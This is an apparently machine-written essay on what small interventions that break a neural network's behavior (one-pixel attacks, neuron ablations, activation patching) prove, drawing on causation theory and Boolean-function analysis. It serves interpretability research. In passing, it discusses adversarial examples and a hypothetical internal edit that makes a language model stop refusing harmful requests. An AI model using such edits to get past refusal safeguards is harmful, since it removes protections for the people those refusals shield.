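# What a minimal intervention that breaks a behavior does and does not prove about it

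## The inference and its terms

Researchers often study a behavior of a brain or artificial neural network by making an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the system's input, internal activity or parameters, and observing the effect. Some look for a *minimal intervention*, the smallest change they can find, on a stated measure of size, that still produces the effect. An intervention that stops or reverses the behavior gives a *breaking result*.

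A very small intervention can break a behavior. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, made image-recognition programs give wrong answers by changing one pixel. Neuroscientists have removed single neurons from fish and looked for changes in how the animals move. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silenced three of a language model's more than 1.1 billion neurons, and its text predictions collapsed.

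People often infer from such a result that there was never much to the behavior, and they usually call it "shallow". An early version of this inference appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Earlier work had found that altering an image too slightly for people to see could change a network's answer. The three researchers took this to suggest that such networks do not learn the true concepts behind the labels and amount to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it.

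### The argument in premise form

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. A tiny change defeats behavior X.
2. A deep behavior would survive a tiny change.
3. So X is shallow.

The conclusion follows if "tiny" means the same thing in both premises and "shallow" means "not deep". Premise 1 is an experimental finding and is usually well supported. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which people who use the argument seldom defend.

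Premise 2 is true by definition if a "deep" behavior means one that survives tiny changes, but then the conclusion only restates premise 1 in more disparaging terms. For the conclusion to add anything, "deep" has to mean something else, such as that many parts produce the behavior or that the system has learned the right concept. Someone then has to show that behaviors of that kind survive tiny changes.

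A house with a blown main fuse is a counterexample to the inference on most readings of "deep". One strip of metal melts and every room goes dark, though the wiring, the lamps and the power station all still work. Lighting the house takes many parts, and nobody could estimate how many from the size of the break in the fuse. An electrician can draw the narrower conclusion that all the current for those rooms passed through that strip.

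Goodfellow and colleagues themselves gave a reason for caution when they pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that multilayer networks can at least represent functions that resist it. They therefore called the criticism of deep networks for this weakness "somewhat misguided". Qin and colleagues make a related inference when they conclude that a handful of neurons governs a model's performance. Their claim is about importance rather than shallowness, but it also moves from a very small breaking change to a description of how the whole system works. Such a change can show that a system needs a part without showing that the part controls what the system does.

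### Classifiers, neurons and transformers

Most of the experiments concern three kinds of object. A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. It typically computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so an intervention changes the answer only when it gives another class the highest score.

A biological *neuron* is a cell that signals to other cells, largely by electrical pulses. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a number called its *activation*. Training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that single artificial neurons often respond to several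 apparently unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work instead with a *direction*, a fixed pattern of values across many neurons that they can add to a network's activity or subtract from it.

A *transformer* is the type of network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. This running list is the *residual stream*. The network consists of layers, and each layer adds two things to the stream. Its *attention heads* move information between positions, so that a name early in a sentence can influence a prediction at the end. Its *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer $L$ is a sum:

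$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input tokens, and the other terms are the contributions of the layers' attention heads and MLPs. The model converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token.

Two features of this design matter for interpreting breaking results. The contributions add up, so several components can push toward the same answer at once. Each layer also computes its contribution from the current state of the stream, so removing an early component changes the input to everything after it. Later components sometimes partly compensate for the removal, which researchers call *self-repair*.

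### What an ablation shows about a part

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the last because zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a value from a carefully matched prompt lets the experimenter change one fact while holding the others constant.

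A *necessary component* is one without which the behavior fails in the conditions tested. A *sufficient component* is one whose activation produces the behavior, given the rest of the system. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behavior occurring when only that component is active. But the test they describe copies a component's activity from one run into another and leaves the rest of the network running, so passing it shows sufficiency only in the weaker sense.

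The word "enough" leads people to confuse necessity with sufficiency. If ablating a part is enough to stop a behavior, the *ablation* is sufficient for the *failure*, and the part was necessary for the behavior in that setting. It does not follow that the part would produce the behavior alone. For example, removing a fuse is enough to turn off the lights in a house, but the fuse can't light the house without power, wiring and bulbs.

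Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two cases with a toy circuit in which parts A and B both feed a third part, C. If C needs both inputs, breaking either one breaks the behavior, but restoring only one in a fully broken circuit does not bring it back. If C needs only one input, breaking A has no effect because B still works, but restoring A in a fully broken circuit brings the behavior back. An experimenter who only breaks parts, one at a time, will therefore find both inputs in the first case and neither in the second.

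The mismatch can occur even in very simple mathematical models. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effect of removing a component and the effect of overwriting it with a value from a contrasting input depend on different quantities, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. In its example, a decision flips only if a score moves by more than 1. Removing any one component moves the score by ½ and leaves the decision unchanged, while overwriting any one of the same components moves it by more than 1 and flips the decision.

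Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe a neuroscience example of this mistake in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*. One of them activated a group of cells in the mouse hippocampus and saw less aggression toward intruders. A marker of recent neural activity then appeared throughout the hippocampus in a pattern typical of seizures, and video confirmed mild seizures in some of the mice. The seizures presumably reduced aggression by interrupting the animals, so the result did not show that these cells inhibit aggression. Lewis and colleagues identify the error as affirming the consequent: if a circuit controls a behavior, manipulating it will alter the behavior, but an altered behavior does not show that the circuit controls it.

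In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

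The phrase "in the conditions tested" also limits the inference. Some studies had found that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not needed for recalling a memory. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a researcher who relied on them might never have discovered that activating it can be sufficient for recall. The safe conclusion was that the region is dispensable under the conditions those studies tested.

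A common reason for such results is *redundancy*, in which several parts or routes can each support the same behavior. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the basic case of two heads that do the same job, so that removing either one changes little and removing both changes a lot. Brain researchers once hoped to combine studies of damage and activation to identify the regions both necessary and sufficient for each task. Redundancy prevented this, and *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* reports the resulting view that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behavioral function.

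A *bottleneck* is the opposite arrangement, a part that every route to the behavior passes through. One system can contain both. A house with thirty lamps and one main fuse stays lit if any one lamp fails, but goes dark if the fuse blows. A claim about *robustness*, the extent to which a behavior survives changes, therefore has to state the class of changes and their size.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

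People who call a behavior shallow may have any of four things in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim may be that *few parts* produce the behavior. An ablation cannot establish this, because it leaves every other part running. The experimenter also has to keep those few parts, disable everything else, and see whether the behavior survives. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, then looked for the smallest set of units that could still perform each of 20 simple tasks with all other units fixed at their average values. One model needed 12 units and 9 connections to close a piece of quoted text with the matching quotation mark. When the researchers deleted the units in such circuits and left the rest of the network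 alone, performance fell severely. Ordinary models of comparable overall quality needed circuits about 16 times as large for the same tasks, so a small part count in one model does not show that other models perform the task with equally few parts.

"Shallow" can also mean that a *gate near the output* decides whether the behavior appears, while earlier stages compute the answer either way. To show this, a researcher needs evidence that the earlier stages still form the answer while the gate is shut, and that opening the gate releases the answer without supplying it from outside. Finding a late component that breaks the behavior when ablated and restores it when repaired is not enough, because that component may be the last stage of the computation. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head that carries "Nobel"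 forward and a later neuron that combines it with "Peace". Restoring the late neuron's activity is enough to bring "Prize" back, but only because the restored value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

A third meaning is that further *training easily reverses* the behavior. Since "easily" is a comparison, the evidence is how many examples, altered parameters or computations the reversal took, compared with what reversing other behaviors takes. Researchers have lacked an agreed measure of ease in work on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that language models gain nearly all their knowledge in their first long phase of training and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that supporters had cited the small number of examples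 needed, the small number of parameters changed, or the success of prompts alone, with no common definition. They propose one measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. On their account, if a task needs only a short program with the model but a long one without it, the model already contains a great deal of information about the task. An easy reversal may therefore reflect how much information the model already had about the *new* behavior, and not only how weakly the old one was established. They set no cutoff for "superficial" because they found no principled way to choose one.

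Finally, a behavior may *rely on superficial cues*, features that accompany the right answer in familiar cases but don't make it right. If changing the input breaks the behavior, the system is sensitive to something that changed. To identify what, an experimenter has to vary the suspected cue and the real property separately. Gao and colleagues found a clear case in a model that closes nested lists of brackets. Its circuit estimates nesting depth from the average density of opening brackets in the text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and it did. But a cue that seems superficial to people can still be informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace image classifiers' errors to patterns that are brittle and meaningless to people but highly predictive in the data, so a classifier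 that uses them has learned something real about its images.

### Four measures of "small"

The other loose word in the argument is "tiny". A change can be small in the number of *inputs* it alters, in the number of internal *units* it alters, in the *size* of each alteration, or in the *effort* someone spent finding it. Three well-known interventions come out very differently:

| Intervention | Inputs changed | Units changed | Size of each change | Search |
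|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 pixel of 1,024 in the smaller images | None directly | Any color the pixel can take | Up to 40,400 candidates per attack |
| Fast gradient sign method | Potentially every pixel | None directly | As little as the smallest step in an 8-bit image | One gradient calculation |
| Masking critical neurons | None | 3 of over 1.1 billion | Activation set to zero | 100 noisy runs to rank neurons, then masking in rank order |

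Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by a minute amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, and these changes add up. Su and colleagues strictly limit the number of pixels changed but not how much each one changes. Neither attack is simply smaller than the other. The size of an edit to a single direction in a language model is similarly hard to judge, since one direction can involve every number in the residual stream.

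Search effort is the measure most easily left out of reports of breaking results, and it affects what premise 1 means. If almost any change of a given size breaks a behavior, the behavior is fragile in the everyday sense. If only one change in many thousands does, an accidental change of the same size will probably leave the behavior intact. The search method also affects whether a change can be called "minimal". Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by their sensitivity to noise in the input, masked them in that order, and stopped once the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had risen at least tenfold. The number of neurons they masked is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would do the same damage, and a different ranking might lead to a smaller set.

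## What breaking a behavior shows by logic alone

Leave aside how a researcher found a change, and take the simplest case: one part changes, everything else about the test stays the same, and the behavior stops. Without further assumptions, this shows that the output depends on that part, in that context, for a change of that size. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical framework for studying the internals of neural networks, give a definition that makes the point exact. A variable $X$ depends directly on a variable $Y$ if

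$$F_X(z, y) \neq F_X(z, y')$$

for some setting $z$ of all the other variables and some pair of values $y$ and $y'$, where $F_X$ is the rule that determines $X$. An output depends indirectly on a part when a chain of direct dependences connects them.

The definition requires only one setting, so one successful break establishes dependence, and no number of failed attempts under other conditions can refute it. But that break does not show how many other settings would behave the same way, or what else the output depends on. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing the activity at one layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

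A small circuit shows how much one result leaves open. Suppose a behavior O appears when a gate G is on and at least one of two interchangeable routes, A and B, is also on:

$$O = G \land (A \lor B)$$

When all three parts are on, turning off G stops the behavior, while turning off A alone or B alone changes nothing. Turning off G would also stop the behavior if G were the only part, or if a thousand routes lay behind it, so a researcher who knows only the effect of turning off G cannot tell these systems apart.

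### INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explained how something can be a cause without producing its effect alone. In his example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, but the other conditions were not sufficient without it. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

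In general, C is an INUS condition of a result when "(C and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for that result, and neither C nor X is sufficient by itself. X stands for the other conditions that C needs, and Y for all the other ways of getting the result. The circuit has two minimal sufficient sets, G with A and G with B, so all three parts are INUS conditions. G is also necessary because it belongs to both sets. Mackie's example of a necessary INUS condition is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets the disease without it, but an immune person can have the virus in their bloodstream and stay well.

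Someone can know that C is an INUS condition without knowing what X and Y are. Mackie called such causal statements "gappy" and compared them to knowing that there is someone at the door without knowing who it is. A breaking result is gappy in the same way, because it places G in a sufficient set that may have one other member or a million. Calling the behavior shallow, in the sense of having few parts, is therefore a guess about X.

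Mackie also held that people look for causes within a *causal field*, a range of cases in which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because they were all exposed. In an ablation study, the field is the set of test runs, so a part that works normally in every run cannot show up as a cause, however much it contributes to the behavior.

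### Causes that a researcher can remove without effect

Route A helps produce the behavior, yet removing it changes nothing. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades because it challenges the natural idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, called that relation causal dependence. He argued that dependence implies causation but not the reverse, because the first event in a causal chain always causes the last, while the last may not depend on the first.

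An effect may not depend on its cause in cases of *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, and fire B would have done so a little later. Fire A is plainly the cause, but the house would have burned without it. Lewis handled such cases by looking for a chain of events from the cause to the effect, each dependent on the one before. Halpern and Pearl instead ask whether the effect would depend on the cause under some other circumstance, such as firefighters reaching the house between the two fires. They allow only circumstances that do not interfere with the process actually under way, which keeps fire B from also counting as a cause.

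In *overdetermination*, two causes act together and either would have been enough. For example, two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Mackie thought that people hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death, and Lewis set symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm intuitions about them. Whichever way philosophers decide, an experimenter still faces the difficulty that removing one bullet does not prevent the death.

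Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applied the ideas of preemption and simultaneous overdetermination to neural networks. If two neurons do the same job, a search that ablates one neuron at a time may miss both. He classed backup attention heads in language models as real cases of preemption, but had no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that contributions in these networks usually add up, so removing one tends to have at least a measurable effect.

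Whether a researcher notices that effect depends on what they record. In his later *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis imagined a neuron that fires more vigorously when two others stimulate it than when only one does. The vigorous firing depends on both inputs, but the neuron would still fire with either one alone. Similarly, a researcher who records only a model's answer sees no change when A is lost, but might detect the loss by recording the model's confidence in that answer.

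Chaining two breaking results together can also mislead. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, if ablating one component silences a second, and ablating the second stops a behavior, ablating the first may still leave the behavior intact. Chaining the results is safe if the second component is a bottleneck and the first can set it to any of its possible values. Mueller sees no general reason to expect single neurons or attention heads to be bottlenecks.

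### Degree of responsibility

Removing A has no effect while B is on, but it stops the behavior once B is off. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this observation into a score. A part's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that part. A part that is not a cause at all scores 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote scores 1, because changing any one of them changes the result. In an election won 11–0, each vote scores 1/6, because five other voters have to switch before one more vote can decide it.

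In the circuit, the behavior already depends on G, so $k = 0$ and G scores 1. It depends on A only after B goes off, which is one change, so A scores 1/2. B scores 1/2 for the same reason. The scores for several circuits, with every part on, show what the result for G leaves out:

| Behavior requires | Score of G | Score of each other part |
|---|---|---|
| G only | 1 | No other parts |
| G and either of two routes | 1 | 1/2 |
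| G and any one of 100 routes | 1 | 1/100 |
| G and both A and B | 1 | 1 |

Breaking the behavior by turning off G establishes the score in the middle column, but nothing about the right-hand column or the number of parts.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity". It reports that in experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, this score was a better predictor of how people assign responsibility within a group than a simple test of whether each member's action made the difference. The score is not a share of the work, since three parts each score 1 in the last row of the table. Shapley values do divide credit into shares, and in the two-route circuit they give G two thirds and A and B one sixth each.

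Chockler and Halpern also connect the score to engineering. If three interchangeable parts each score 1/3, the system can survive any two of them failing together. A part that scores 1 is a single point of failure. The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the scores when a minimal intervention removes several parts. Suppose that removals can only harm the behavior in a circuit, and that removing $m$ parts stops it but removing any fewer of them does not. Each of those parts then scores at least $1/m$, because removing it stops the behavior once the other $m-1$ are off.

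Backup parts complicate the score. Suppose B is normally off and comes on only when A fails, so removing A still has no effect on the behavior. Chockler and Halpern let an analyst hold other parts in their actual states without counting this as a change. With B held off, the behavior depends on A, so A scores 1. If the analyst rules out that situation as unrealistic, because B would in fact come on, then someone has to disable B first, which counts as a change and lowers A's score to 1/2. In an artificial network, a researcher can create the situation by freezing B at its usual value while ablating A.

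Halpern later revised the definition of a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses his modified version, which lets an analyst hold other parts fixed only at their actual values. B is actually on in the original circuit, and with B on, the behavior does not depend on A. Under the modified definition, neither route is a cause by itself, and only the two together are a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model, and think people should argue openly about which model best represents the situation.

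Finding the scores of redundant parts is much harder than finding G. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples to test. Chockler and Halpern report that even when every part has just two states, computing the score is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Mueller suggests an easier partial remedy for networks, in which researchers remove active components and also activate inactive ones to see whether the behavior appears.

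### What a few bits can release

Breaking a behavior supports a much stronger conclusion if the system then does something skilled. Identifying one unit among ten million takes about 24 bits, since $2^{24}$ is roughly 16.8 million. Setting that unit to a 16-bit value brings the total to 40 bits, the size of five characters of plain text.

Suppose this intervention makes a language model stop refusing a request and write a fluent, accurate page of 3,000 characters. The intervention's 40 bits cannot have supplied all of the page's grammar, vocabulary and facts. If the prompt did not supply them either, the model must already have had the means to produce them. The ability was *latent*, meaning that the model had it but was not displaying it.

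With the model, the prompt and any random choices fixed, a 40-bit intervention can select at most $2^{40}$ outputs, or about 1.1 trillion. That is a tiny fraction of the possible 3,000-character strings, nearly all of which are nonsense. A system with no relevant ability would almost certainly fail to write a good page under any of these interventions. This holds even if a researcher tried millions of settings and kept the best one, because whatever the researcher learned from the search could enter the model only through those 40 bits.

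The argument weakens as the change gets larger. Retraining that resets ten million parameters at 16 bits each can introduce 160 million bits, enough to hold the text of many books. Editing a direction of 4,000 numbers can introduce 64,000 bits, or about 8,000 characters. If a short recipe computes that direction from the model's own activity, the relevant quantity is the length of the recipe, including any example prompts it uses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure information in a similar way, by program length.

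The argument also requires the output to contain more information than the change could. The one-pixel attack on a small image doesn't meet this requirement. Choosing one of 1,024 pixels takes 10 bits and choosing its color takes 24, while a label for one of ten classes contains fewer than 4 bits. The change could therefore encode the entire wrong label, so the error alone is not evidence of a latent ability.

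A breakdown also doesn't require any latent ability. A damaged system may go silent, repeat one word or produce gibberish. Only skilled behavior requires a mechanism for that skill, and gibberish takes no skill, however long it is. The mice that attacked less while they were having seizures did not reveal a latent capacity for peaceful behavior, and a language model whose predictions collapse after an ablation does not reveal a latent ability to predict badly.

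Even when a small intervention clearly reveals a latent ability, it supports a conclusion only about the behavior it released, not about the one it broke. For example, a model could have extensive machinery for recognizing and declining harmful requests, equally extensive machinery for answering them, and a small mechanism that selects between the two. Changing that mechanism would show that the model can answer harmful requests, but not how extensive or well built its machinery for refusing them is.

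### Triggers and causes that shape the detail

*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, by the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. An effect regularly follows its *triggering cause*, and a *structuring cause* is what makes the trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In an artificial network, the architecture and the training are among the structuring causes. A one-unit change that makes the network produce a page of fluent text is a trigger, and its small size doesn't indicate how much structure is involved in producing the text.

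Biologists make a related distinction between permissive and instructive causes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers how a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, can start the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say the protein merely permits this development. Calcott explores the philosopher James Woodward's suggestion that *specificity* can clarify the distinction. Roughly, a cause is specific to the extent that its different states lead to different states of the effect. A thermostat dial is a fairly specific cause of a room's temperature, because each setting gives a different temperature. The boiler's power switch is less specific, because it has only two settings and only allows the heating to run.

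Testing a unit's specificity requires more than a single break. One experiment is to set the unit to a hundred different values and compare the outputs. If the outputs fall into two groups, with the behavior present in one and absent in the other, the unit acts as a switch over that range. If the model writes about a different subject at each value, the unit helps determine the content. Its contribution is still limited, because choosing among a hundred subjects takes fewer than 7 bits, and the rest of the system has to supply what the model writes about each one.

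## Why robust systems can be overturned by small changes

A small, well-chosen change can overturn a system's output even when thousands of parts support that output. Majority voting is a simple example, because every voter does the same job and none is a bottleneck.

### Majority vote

Suppose 10,001 people vote yes or no by tossing fair coins. Most of the yes and no votes cancel out, and the average gap between the two sides is only about

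$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} \approx 80 \qquad (n = 10{,}001)$$

A voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so about 40 switches, or 0.4% of the votes, reverse an average result. The average gap grows with the square root of the number of voters, so reversing the result in a larger electorate takes more switches but a smaller share of the voters. With a million voters, about 400 switches are enough, or 0.04%.

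A single vote decides the result only if the other 10,000 split 5,000 to 5,000, which happens about 0.8% of the time. An experimenter who switched one vote at a time would find no decisive vote in more than 98% of these elections, and might conclude that the results were secure.

The result also depends on who switches. If yes wins by 79 votes, 40 switches reverse the result only if all 40 come from the yes side. For 40 voters picked at random, the chance of that is about one in a trillion. Garban and Steif (2011), in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*, classify majority vote as *noise stable*, meaning that small random changes in the votes seldom alter the result. If everyone votes by coin toss and each voter has a 1% chance of tossing again, the winner changes in only about 4.5% of elections.

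Parity behaves in the opposite way. The answer is yes if the number of yes votes is even, so any single switch reverses it. After the same 1% of random re-tossing, the new answer is no better than a coin toss at predicting the old one. In a dictatorship, one voter's choice is the result, so a switch by that voter reverses it. The smallest change that reverses the answer is therefore one vote under both rules, even though parity uses all 10,001 votes and a dictatorship uses only one.

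### How evenly a system can spread influence

A *Boolean function* is any rule that turns $n$ yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The *influence* of an input is the chance that changing it changes the output when all the inputs are random:

$$I_i(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the list of inputs $x$ with input $i$ changed. Each voter in a majority vote has an influence of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Kahn, Kalai and Linial asked in 1988 how far a rule can reduce the influence of its most influential input. They proved that for every Boolean function some input satisfies

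$$I_i(f) \geq c \, \text{Var}(f) \, \frac{\log n}{n}$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive constant. The variance $\text{Var}(f)$ is largest when both answers are equally likely and falls to zero when the answer never changes. In words, a rule that gives both answers reasonably often cannot spread influence so evenly that every input falls far below $(\log n)/n$.

*A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) also describes a consequence of the theorem for groups of inputs. If a rule with $n$ inputs gives both answers about equally often, some group of order $n/\log n$ inputs can force a chosen answer almost every time, provided the group's values are set after the other inputs are known. The group's share of the inputs shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

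Garban and Steif use an example by Ben-Or and Linial, called *tribes*, to show that the bound for a single input can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Voters belong to small groups, and the answer is yes if any group votes yes unanimously. With 1,000 groups of ten, random votes give a yes about 62% of the time. A given voter is decisive only about 0.07% of the time, less than a tenth as often as in a majority vote.

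Yet switching one or two votes can overturn more than 90% of results. When the answer is no, some group almost always has nine yes votes, and its tenth member can change the answer. When the answer is yes, usually only one or two groups are unanimous, and switching one vote in each changes the answer to no. The decisive voters differ from one election to the next, which is why each voter has so little influence on average.

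| Rule | Chance that a given vote is decisive | Switches that reverse a typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 100% for one voter, 0% for the rest | 1 |
| Parity of 10,001 votes | 100% | 1 |
| Tribes, 1,000 groups of ten | 0.07% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| Majority of 10,001 votes | 0.8% | About 40 |

A system's behavior can also be easy to prevent but hard to produce. In an example that Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani adapt from the mathematician Ehud Friedgut, each of $n$ parts takes one of $n$ values at random, and the output is 1 only if no part takes the value 0. With 1,000 parts, the output is 1 about 36.8% of the time. Any one part can prevent this by taking the value 0, but ten parts together can raise the chance of a 1 only to 37.1%, because any of the other 990 may still take the value 0. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved that, whatever the number of values, some group of order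 $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ parts can force at least one of the two outputs almost every time, though the example shows that the group may not be able to force the other.

### Distances on a high-dimensional cube

Geometry explains why balanced rules are so easy to overturn. The $2^n$ possible lists of yes-or-no inputs are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and the distance between two corners is the number of inputs on which they differ. Take any set $S$ of corners that makes up a share $\mu(S)$ of the whole. A standard result, which *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applies to classifiers, gives a lower limit on the share of corners within $b$ changes of that set:

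$$\mu(S_b) \geq 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(S)}$$

If $S$ contains half the corners, at least 96% of all corners lie within $2\sqrt{n}$ changes of it. For 10,001 inputs, that is 200 changes, or 2% of the inputs. This is true whatever the shape of $S$, so it applies to any rule, however elaborate, that accepts half of all possible combinations of inputs.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, used a sharper result, Harper's inequality. Under this inequality, balls have the fewest corners nearby among sets of a given size, where a ball is all the corners within a fixed distance of one center. The yes side of a majority vote is a ball centered on a unanimous yes, so by this measure majority vote is the hardest to overturn of all the rules that give each answer half the time. Even so, switching 100 votes is enough to change the result in about 95% of random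 elections with 10,001 voters.

Diochnos and colleagues applied the inequality to a classifier that is wrong on 1% of random inputs. When $n$ is large, half of all inputs lie within about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ changes of a mistake, and 99% lie within about $2.34\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, these distances are 117 and 234 changes. Proving that a nearby mistake exists doesn't show how to find it, but *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that an efficient algorithm can find one with on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ changes when the components of an input vary independently.

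### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and answers yes if the total is zero or more. Suppose the total is 2, and an experimenter can change any input by one unit in whichever direction lowers the total. Changing an input with weight $w$ then lowers the total by $|w|$. The cheapest way to flip the answer is to start with the largest weights, so the number of changes needed is the smallest $k$ for which

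$$|w_{(1)}| + |w_{(2)}| + \dots + |w_{(k)}| > 2$$

where $w_{(1)}$ is the largest weight in absolute size, $w_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. If the largest weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, two changes lower the total by 1.7 and three lower it by 2.2, which flips the answer. If every weight is 0.05, 40 changes bring the total exactly to zero and the 41st flips it.

We can't tell how many inputs the classifier uses from the fact that three changes flip its answer. Suppose it has another 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05. The same three changes still flip the answer, even though the other inputs now account for 96% of the total weight.

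The equal-weight classifier resists a few large changes better than the one with unequal weights, but many tiny changes together can still change its decision. If it has 1,000 inputs, moving each by only 0.041 of a unit lowers the total by 2.05.

### Networks with *m* classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) extended this kind of reasoning to deep networks in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They considered networks built from *ReLUs*, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that it acts as a linear function of its input within any region where no ReLU switches on or off, and that this function can differ between regions.

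The network computes one score for each of $m$ classes. Let $x$ be an input that it puts in one class and $y$ any input that it puts in another. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Move in a straight line from $x$ to $y$. The $m$ scores trace out a path of straight segments, which bends where a ReLU switches on or off.
2. Return to $x$, choose any $m$ input coordinates and freeze all the others. Nearby, the network is now a linear function from $m$ adjustable numbers to $m$ scores.
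3. Solve for the adjustment that moves the scores a short way along the path. There are $m$ equations and $m$ unknowns, so a solution normally exists.
4. Repeat, solving new equations each time a ReLU switches, until the scores equal those of $y$.

The final input gets exactly the same scores as $y$ but differs from $x$ in at most $m$ coordinates, even if the procedure adjusts those coordinates thousands of times. Shamir and colleagues recommend one extra coordinate because the procedure can get stuck at a boundary where a ReLU switches. Crossing the boundary may change the equations so that the solution points back across it, and the extra coordinate provides a way around.

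They tested this on a small network that sorts 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Their procedure failed when it changed 10 pixels but succeeded with 11. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a 7 as any other digit.

In this argument, the number of coordinates that must change depends on the number of classes, not on the network's depth or number of neurons. A ten-class network with a billion neurons would need no more changes than a small ten-class network. So if the assumptions hold, a low count is not evidence that only a few parts produce the classification.

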